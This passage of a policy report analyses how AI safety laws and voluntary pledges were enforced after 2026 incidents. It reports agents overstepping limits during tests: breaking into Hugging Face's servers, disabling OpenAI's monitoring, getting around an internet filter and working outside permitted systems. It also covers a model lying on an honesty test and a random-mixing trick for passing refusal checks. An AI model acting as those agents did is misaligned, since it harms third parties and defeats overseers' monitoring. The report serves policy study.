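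The Act's text does not clearly support that reading. A company places a model on the market by offering it to customers, and an agent breaking into a server is not such an offer. Bloomberg's sources describe a different argument, that the incidents may show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument better, because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers risks from developing a model. But the provider of a model that has never reached the market can still argue that Article 55 does not apply to it yet.

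The Commission may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, because CBS News describes only one of the two models in the July test as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would struggle to argue that everything it did with the model was work done before release. The unreleased model would remain the harder case, which is awkward for the Commission because OpenAI described it as the more capable of the two.

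### The internal deployment gap

The dispute over testing is part of a wider problem that Kwon and Casper described six months before the attack, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The paper examines the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in the US Congress. Kwon and Casper argue that companies may run their riskiest systems internally, where models often have weaker safeguards and more access. An internal research agent, for instance, might be able to change the code on a developer's servers, which an outside customer's chatbot can't do. They identify three ways such systems can escape oversight, and the events of 2026 support some of these more strongly than others.

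It is often unclear whether a rule covers a company's internal use of its models. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither it nor New York's act defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers many internal systems, because putting a system into service for a company's own use can count as placing the underlying model on the market.

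The break-ins confirm that scope is a problem, but the paper does not settle whether an agent being tested counts as internally deployed. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as real work inside the company and distinguish it from development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a regulator who accepted the paper's reading of the AI Act might still have to treat them as exempt. The internal agents that disabled OpenAI's monitoring are closer to what Kwon and Casper meant by internal deployment.

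An assessment of an internal AI model can quickly go out of date. Regulators usually assess a product at fixed moments, such as before its release, but a company can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or let it work with other models. Under SB 53, the state gets a summary of internal risks about every three months. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and changes daily throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company would not have had to disclose anything in the meantime if it judged each change too small to matter.

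The break-ins offer little evidence for this. In the cases with published explanations, the immediate fault was in the testing environment. OpenAI's environment had a flaw that the agents exploited, and Anthropic's testing partner had left a connection to the internet. A fresh assessment of the model on the morning of the test would not have fixed either problem. Timing still matters for reporting, because an attack that lasts two and a half days is over long before a quarterly summary is due.

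Outsiders can learn about a publicly sold AI model from user complaints and researchers' tests. Kwon and Casper argue that there is no such evidence for models used only inside a company, so a regulator may not know which company to question or what to ask for. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

These events strongly support the paper, though an internal model does leave evidence when it breaks into somebody else's computers, which is how Hugging Face found out. But victims can report only the intrusions they notice. Bonta's office learned of more than 80 losses of control because it had a reason to ask OpenAI about them, and it says that, even with a subpoena, it is still waiting for details of what happened inside the company.

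### General law and AI law

In the United States, general law has so far had more effect than AI-specific law. SB 53 led to no mandatory report on the Hugging Face attack, while laws on nuisance and unfair competition led to a subpoena and a lawsuit. General law could also provide a stronger remedy, because a judge could order OpenAI to make its testing environments secure, whereas the state can only seek fines under SB 53.

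European regulators are using the AI Act, which has already expanded the Commission's powers. The Next Web reports that before the Act's enforcement powers began, the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model until the company agreed in June. In October, when voluntary documents were not enough, the Commission could send requests backed by fines.

California's lead may not last. Bonta has to persuade a court that old, broadly worded laws cover a new kind of accident. If he loses, the state will have little left to use against a similar break-in. A win would help with OpenAI but would not directly bind Anthropic, Meta or Google. General law also gives developers little guidance before a test, because a court decides only afterwards whether their precautions were good enough.

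The table counts days from 13 July, when the attack ended. OpenAI disclosed its role eight days later.

| Authority | Legal basis | First formal step | Days from the attack | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | None; the state found the attack below the reporting threshold | – | No report required |
| California Attorney General | Public nuisance; Unfair Competition Law | Investigation, opened by 6 September | 55 at most | Subpoena after about 80 days; lawsuit after 126 days; no ruling |
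| Coalition of 15 states | General powers of state attorneys general | Joint demand for transparency in August | 19 to 49 | Demand made; no joint lawsuit reported |
| Governor of California | Executive order | Order of 18 September | 67 | Recommendations due on 16 November |
| Federal Trade Commission | General law on unfair and deceptive practices | Industry-wide inquiry that began before OpenAI's disclosure | – | Inquiry confirmed on 30 September |
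| European Commission | EU AI Act | Requests for information about the break-ins, sent by 14 October | 93 at most | Replies received on 24 November; formal proceedings reportedly planned |

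## How does weak enforcement change what developers do?

When enforcement is weak, a developer risks less by skipping a safeguard. Even a careful developer can become less willing to keep its safeguards if it expects rivals to skip theirs and get ahead. Most of the theory behind these claims comes from economic models of companies that care only about their own payoffs. Real companies have other motives too, so the models are better at describing the pressures on a developer than at predicting what it will do.

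### The deterrence calculation

The basic model comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money in other ways. The gain can be the money a firm saves by skipping a precaution, such as pollution-control equipment (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*).

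A frontier developer has to consider lost customers and accidents as well as fines. It profits from skipping a safeguard when

g > p(F + R) + qL.

- g is the gain from skipping the safeguard, including the value of an earlier release. It rises if rivals are skipping theirs, because stopping to run tests then costs the developer its place in the market.
- p is the chance that an authority catches the developer and sanctions it. It falls when the authority lacks staff, information or the will to act, and it is zero if no rule covers the conduct.
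- F is the fine. A regulator that settles for less than the maximum lowers it.
- R is the trust and the contracts the developer loses when the authority exposes it. A confidential settlement may reduce R to almost nothing.
- q is the extra chance of an accident without the safeguard. Enforcement doesn't change q directly, but a developer that has skipped its tests may not know how large q is.
- L is the harm from an accident that the developer would have to pay for. It is low if victims have no right to sue or can't prove whose model hurt them.

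Suppose a developer gains $150 million by skipping a set of safety tests, and that R and L are zero. Even if California were certain to catch the developer, a single fine at SB 53's maximum of $1 million would leave it $149 million better off. If the developer's turnover is $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is $1.2 billion. That fine would deter the developer if p exceeded 150 / 1,200, or 12.5 per cent.

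A regulator could easily fall short of 12.5 per cent. It has to notice the breach, prove it and decide to impose the fine. If it has an even chance at each step, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or exactly 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose customers would cancel $500 million of contracts if the regulator exposed the breach, and that skipping the tests adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident for which the developer would owe $5 billion. The expected cost of the accident, qL, is $50 million. The table shows how high p must be for the developer to do better by running the tests.

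| | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No lost contracts, no liability | Never deters | 12.5% |
| $500 million in lost contracts | 29.9% | 8.8% |
| $50 million in expected liability | Never deters | 8.3% |
| Both | 20.0% | 5.9% |

With the $1 million fine, almost all the deterrence comes from the lost contracts. A state with small fines can still influence a developer by publishing its breaches, provided customers care about them and have another supplier. Liability could also deter a developer without any regulator. If skipping the tests added more than 3 percentage points to the chance of an accident, the expected damages would exceed $150 million and the developer would run the tests anyway.

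Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because nobody can pay more than they own. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might save $150 million by skipping a safeguard, which adds a 0.1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost to society is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $100 million (0.1 per cent of $100 billion), so it still comes out ahead by at least $50 million.

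Delay also weakens fines, because a company cares less about money it might have to pay years from now. If the developer discounts future costs at 15 per cent a year, a $1.2 billion fine due in five years counts as about $600 million today, and the necessary p doubles to about 25 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to incident reports. Suppose a developer has had an incident that no outsider knows about, and would lose $500 million of contracts if the news came out. If it stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that the state finds out, fines it $1 million and makes the incident public. Staying silent therefore costs about $100 million on average, while a public report costs $500 million. California keeps incident reports confidential, which makes reporting cheaper for the developer.

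Lawsuits by victims can partly make up for a weak regulator. Polinsky and Shavell argue that private enforcement works well when victims know who injured them, and that public enforcement is often better when finding the culprit takes effort. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed whose agents were responsible.

A regulator also needs more information to punish fault than to punish harm. To fine a company for harm, the regulator only has to measure the damage. Polinsky and Shavell explain that to decide whether the company should have taken a precaution, the regulator must also know what the precaution would have cost. Most duties in frontier AI laws either require this judgment about precautions or depend on what the developer promised.

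In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling F and R together. Large fines look cheaper because they need no extra inspectors. Fleury's (2019) *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* explains that, for Becker, the optimal amount of crime is the one that minimises the combined cost of crime and of fighting it. But Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offences respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If AI companies behave that way, a huge fine that regulators almost never impose will deter them less than the formula suggests.

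Polinsky and Shavell cite surveys of empirical research on law enforcement for ordinary crime and environmental rules. It is uncertain how far those findings apply to a few very rich companies whose breaches are rare and mostly hidden.

### Racing against rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

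A team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

or total safety if this comes to 1 or more. The formula follows from weighing a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a successful rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal.

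With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams but they are half as hostile (e = 0.5), both choose total safety. In this version of the model, teams choose safety when skill matters much more than corner-cutting, when there are few teams, or when they don't greatly mind losing to each other.

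Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to win. This is an argument for sending some capability results to a regulator instead of showing them to competitors, but not for keeping safety practices secret.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but we can add one. Without rules, each of the two hostile teams has an expected payoff of 0.25. If a regulator makes both choose s = 1, each still wins half the time and there are no disasters, so each team's expected payoff doubles to 0.5.

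Now suppose that one team obeys the rule and the other escapes it:

1. The team that escapes does best by lowering its safety to about 0.82. It then wins two races out of three, and the obedient team's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.33.
2. The obedient team can raise its payoff to about 0.43 by lowering its own safety to 0.7.
3. The other team responds with a further cut, and the cuts continue until both teams are at 0.5 with a payoff of 0.25.

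A developer that is willing to comply with a rule may stop complying once it expects a rival to escape enforcement, even if the rule itself has not changed. Both developers then end up worse off than if the first had kept complying, but neither can improve its position alone.

### When regulation helps a race and when it harms

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study a race that lasts many rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions in every round. An unsafe developer skips them and moves faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers earn a little in each round and a large prize at the end. A regulator detects unsafe conduct with some probability, and a developer it catches earns nothing for that round.

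The model is evolutionary, meaning developers copy whichever strategy earns the most instead of calculating the best one. They can always be safe, never be safe, or start safe and then match the rival's last move.

In a short race the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback:

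- Below 33 per cent, developers earn more if all of them are unsafe, and they become unsafe. Forcing them to be safe reduces the total benefit.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would earn more if all of them were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads anyway. This is where regulation helps.
- Above 78 per cent, safe conduct spreads without regulation.

For other speeds, the two limits are 1 − 1/k and 1 − 1/(3k), where k is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. At the lower limit, the extra speed exactly makes up for the risk of losing everything. The upper limit is higher because an unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize, and avoiding losing the prize to an unsafe rival is worth more to each developer than the speed alone.

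Neither limit depends on the chance of detection. In one simulation, the regulator caught unsafe conduct half the time and the risk of a setback was 60 per cent, but unsafe developers still took over. As with the $1 million fine, the penalty was too small for detection to matter, because developers who were caught lost a share of a benefit worth 4 per round, while the final prize was worth 100 per round.

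Developers that begin safely and copy their rivals don't change these results. So a company's promise to be careful as long as everyone else is achieves little in a short race. In a long race, the earnings in each round matter more than the distant prize, and unsafe developers become rare if they are likely enough either to be caught or to suffer a setback.

The warning about over-regulation depends on how Han and colleagues measure social welfare, which they define as the average payoff of the developers. They find the same limits when a setback also hurts the other developers in the race. But if a disaster also kills people who have no stake in the race, unsafe development benefits society only at lower levels of risk than the model implies. A regulator would also need to know how long the race will last and how likely a setback is, and nobody knows either. Han and colleagues say they rely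 on theory because data on the AI race are hard to get.

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models stronger penalties. Safe developers can slow down unsafe ones, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them, but doing so also slows the safe developers. If the penalty is heavy enough to halt the race and the prize is large, safe development prevails across the whole middle range of risk. Lighter penalties work in some conditions, but where the risk is low, penalties can hold back useful innovation. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid that problem in several of the scenarios.

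In these models, taking away a developer's lead works better as a penalty than taking a little of its income. By that standard, the European Commission's power to pull an AI model from the market may matter more than its power to fine.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A rule can also fail when every company obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a low safety standard can leave a product less safe than no standard at all. Their model has a regulator, a generalist company that builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. They move in this order:

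1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how much safety to build in, or drops out.
4. The specialist decides how much to add, or drops out.
5. They sell the product and divide the revenue.

In the simplest version, customers pay for safety, so revenue equals the final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally and face no rule, each adds 0.25. The final safety level is then 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

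Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49 but sets no requirement for the generalist. The generalist can cut its own safety work to zero, because the specialist must reach 0.49 however safe the model it receives is. The specialist's share of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.2401, so it stays in business with a profit of only 0.0049. The generalist spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

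Safety can fall further. At a standard of 0.38, the generalist's half of the revenue is 0.19, still slightly more than 0.1875, so it again cuts its work to zero and final safety drops to 0.38. A standard of 0.30 has no effect, because the generalist would earn only 0.15 by cutting. In this example, the rule lowers safety when the standard is between 0.375 and 0.50.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, such a range exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range is wider when the generalist's share is larger. They also simulated 49,686 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the standard was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist. A uniform standard can be weak in one market and strict in another, and in one example with three specialists, it lowered safety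 in two of their markets.

The effect disappears if the standard is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached without it. Binding both companies gives the best results. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist, the final safety level doubles from 0.50 to 1, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

The companies could not reach this outcome through a promise alone, because the specialist would gain by breaking it. Once the generalist has built in 0.5, the specialist earns 0.3125 by adding 0.25, but only 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it promised. The generalist would then earn only 0.125 if the specialist added 0.25, and would regret trusting it. An enforced rule removes the incentive to break the promise, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. They may also hope that a rule will burden their rivals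 more than themselves.

In this model, every company that stays in the market complies with the standard, so "weak" means that the standard is low. But lax enforcement can have the same effect. If a law sets duties for both the generalist and the small local firms that build on its technology, but officials enforce it only against the local firms, the generalist effectively has no minimum standard to meet. A host country may be in this position when it can punish local companies that build on a foreign AI model but not the model's developer. Britain's preference for regulating AI at the point of use carries a similar risk.

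The result depends on the generalist having already invested in safety that it can then cut. Such investment is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as bad medical advice. It is less plausible for preventing help with biological weapons, because most victims would not be customers and buyers may pay little for protection. The specialist must also be able to supply the safety measures that the generalist leaves out, but no specialist can secure the developer's model weights or stop its agents from escaping during a test.

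### Regulators have incentives too

Regulators partly choose p, which the deterrence formula treats as fixed. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators who decide whether to enforce them.

A developer does better by complying when

u × x × z > c,

where u is the penalty, x is the share of users who trust AI, z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and c is the cost of making a safe product. If c is 10, u is 100 and everyone trusts AI, more than 10 per cent of regulators must enforce the rules. If none of them does, no penalty is large enough.

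In the basic version, no regulator enforces the rules. Regulators receive funding whenever people use AI, whether or not they have enforced anything, and enforcement costs them money, so they are always better off doing nothing.

One remedy is to reward regulators for catching violators. Suppose a regulator spends 1 unit on enforcement and gains 5 for each violator it catches, after subtracting the cost of punishment. If everyone uses AI, the regulator comes out ahead only while more than 20 per cent of developers are breaking the rules. Below that level, regulators lose interest in enforcement, so the reward can reduce violations but can't eliminate them.

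The other remedy relies on users. If they can see a regulator's record and refuse to use AI when the record is bad, a regulator that does nothing loses its funding. The regulator will therefore enforce the rules as long as that funding is worth more than the cost of enforcement. This incentive remains even when developers behave well.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the prediction that regulators never enforce is too strong for public authorities. Elected prosecutors and EU officials can gain from a visible case even if it costs their office money, though governments also have reasons to be lenient with companies they host. Alalawi and colleagues themselves suggest that regulators may be self-interested when governments delegate enforcement to private audit firms. The mandatory audits in Illinois will be such an arrangement.

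Relying on users as a remedy has practical problems. People can't judge a regulator whose work they don't see, as with China's filing reviews. They also can't protect themselves by refusing to use a product if the danger comes from somebody else's use of it. For example, an AI agent can attack a company that has never bought anything from the agent's developer.

### Gaming a compliance test

Even a determined regulator needs a way to tell safe models from unsafe ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a test can exclude every provider that breaks the rules without excluding any that follow them, in the common case where the regulator sees only a model's outputs.

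Their answer is that this works only if every random mixture of failing models also fails (there is also a technical condition about borderline cases). Checklists often break this rule. Take the two refusal tests in China's chatbot standard, with limits of at least 95 per cent for forbidden questions and at most 5 per cent for acceptable ones. Imagine a company with two models that both fail:

| | Forbidden questions refused | Acceptable questions refused | Result |
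|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 8% | Fails |
| Model B | 92% | 0% | Fails |
| Random choice between A and B | 96% | 4% | Passes |

The company can send each question to model A or model B at random and pass on average without improving either model. This is arguably not cheating, since the service meets the standard as written, but a user who wants a forbidden answer can keep asking until model B replies.

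A regulator could close this loophole by adding the two kinds of error together and setting a single limit of, say, 7 per cent. Model A, model B and any mixture of them would then fail, because their errors total 8 per cent. But an honest company with a single model that makes 4 per cent of each error would also fail, although it met the original standard. Singh and colleagues show that under rules of this type, a regulator must either admit some cheats or exclude some honest companies.

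For rules that do satisfy their condition, they propose a licence that works like a bet. A provider pays an entry fee, and the better its model does on the test, the more it is allowed to earn in the market. A provider that knows its model breaks the rules expects to lose money and stays away, so the regulator doesn't have to know in advance who is honest.

A small experiment tested this with two programs that tell land birds from water birds. One relied heavily on the picture's background, which the rule was meant to prevent. The program that followed the rule eventually earned the maximum of 250, while the other never recovered its entry fee of 15.

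Sorting bird pictures is much easier to test than dangerous abilities in a frontier model. The scheme also relies on the test reflecting how the service treats real users, which it won't if the developer has learned the questions and trained its model to pass.

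## Do developers keep safety promises that nobody enforces?

Developers keep some safety promises that nobody enforces. They are best at keeping those that demand little or help sell the product. The largest companies have weakened the most demanding one, a promise to stop work if a model became too dangerous. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted valuable work even though no authority had ordered them to.

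### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on what their systems can do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

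They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The weakest category was the security of model weights, which averaged 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The strongest was watermarking and other ways of labelling AI-generated content, at 92 per cent, but half the companies made no image or audio models and so had little to do. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information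 with the government.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well but keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies also never promised to publish proof. Other scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step on the vaguest promises, so Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. They also couldn't tell which steps the companies would have taken without promising to.

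### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The total later reached 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own limits.

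The first promise is easy to check, because anyone can look for the document. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names 11 signatories with a framework and seven without. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The 11 include xAI, whose February 2025 draft was mostly placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI published a fuller version six months late. So at most half of the signatories met the deadline with a finished framework.

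The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that Gallagher writes for, applied a stricter test that February and found that most of the original 16, including Meta, had not kept all their promises. Eight of the 20 still had no framework in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

A published framework may still promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have promised far more without inventing anything new.

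Much of the problem was vague wording. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and they often didn't make clear who would decide. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry's standards fall together. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework.

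### An independent index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
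| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and two years later it still had no published framework.

The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

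These grades depend heavily on judgment, because the experts could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and one of the experts heads a group that lobbies for regulation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The index only covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

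### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. If tests had shown that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and Anthropic had not yet protected the model's weights well enough for that level, it would have had to stop. PC Gamer quotes the company's commitment to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

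Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February, without that commitment. The company now publishes roadmaps of its safety goals and risk reports on its models. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It might therefore still pause when it is well ahead and pausing would hurt it least, but not in a close race, where the models in the previous section predict the most corner-cutting.

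Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. The racing model predicts something close to this for a careful team that expects its rival to escape the rules.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced a ruinous delay. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict pledge can make the tests it depends on less reliable when the company runs them itself. An outside tester with nothing to lose from a delay would reduce that problem.

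Many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. These caveats weaken the charge of a broken promise, but they also mean that the pledge never offered the public much protection in a close race between developers.

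Making promises legally binding may lead companies to promise less in the documents the law covers. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. If that is accurate, California can fine Anthropic for breaking the vague framework but not the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.

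### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, and therefore SB 53, at least twice.

The watchdog's first complaint, in February 2026, was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). The watchdog argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

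OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, Fortune (2026) reports. But according to Gallagher, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to test for this ability, which makes the lack of evidence for it less reassuring. Two outside commentators, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity. No independent body could settle the argument before the release.

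The second complaint is about risk tiers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI had published no tiers for its first three major releases after that, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

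OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that this framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the July attack made public.

OpenAI had tested for that danger, however. Its published safety report on Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That evidence is relevant, but it doesn't give Astra a tier, which determines the safeguards OpenAI must use under the new framework. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. The Attorney General could demand to see them, but a watchdog can only point out that they haven't been published.

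The possible fines are small. Three releases at the maximum of $1 million each would cost OpenAI $3 million. If a court treated each of the 12 missing tiers as a separate violation, the total would be $12 million.

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a case over either complaint. California's November lawsuit does not rest directly on SB 53. But if the state wins on its claim that OpenAI misled the public, that would show that consumer-protection law can hold a company liable for a misleading safety promise, even one that no AI law required.

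The watchdog has made similar complaints about other companies, and its clearest example is xAI. In August 2025 xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding tool. Nobody could fine xAI for this because SB 53 was not yet in force.

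### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in the months after the Hugging Face attack:

- In early August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026).
- On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).
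- On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In late September OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
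- Days later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed the news that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on.

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, then paused six months later. OpenAI had also weakened its pledge. The text of a pledge is evidently a poor guide to what a company will do after a serious accident.

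OpenAI said the stronger security had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody outside the company has checked those costs, and OpenAI had a reason to stress them while it was under investigation. Some of the cost may have helped it against smaller rivals; Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune that competitors may find such safeguards harder to afford. In the same month, OpenAI asked California to make stronger security compulsory for everyone.

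### Self-restraint, fear or embarrassment?

The August pauses are weak evidence of motive. By then the attack had been public for weeks, 15 states were demanding answers and the European Commission was in talks with both companies. A conscientious company would have stopped, but so would one worried only about regulators or its reputation.

OpenAI's September decisions are better evidence of self-restraint. According to Press Trust of India, the pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported this incident itself. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra also surfaced in internal tests, whose results outsiders would not normally see. But the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, which would make it a response to a much more embarrassing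 event. California was already investigating OpenAI, and another escape would have strengthened the state's case.

OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about sales, because few businesses would give an agent access to their computers if it might enter systems without permission.

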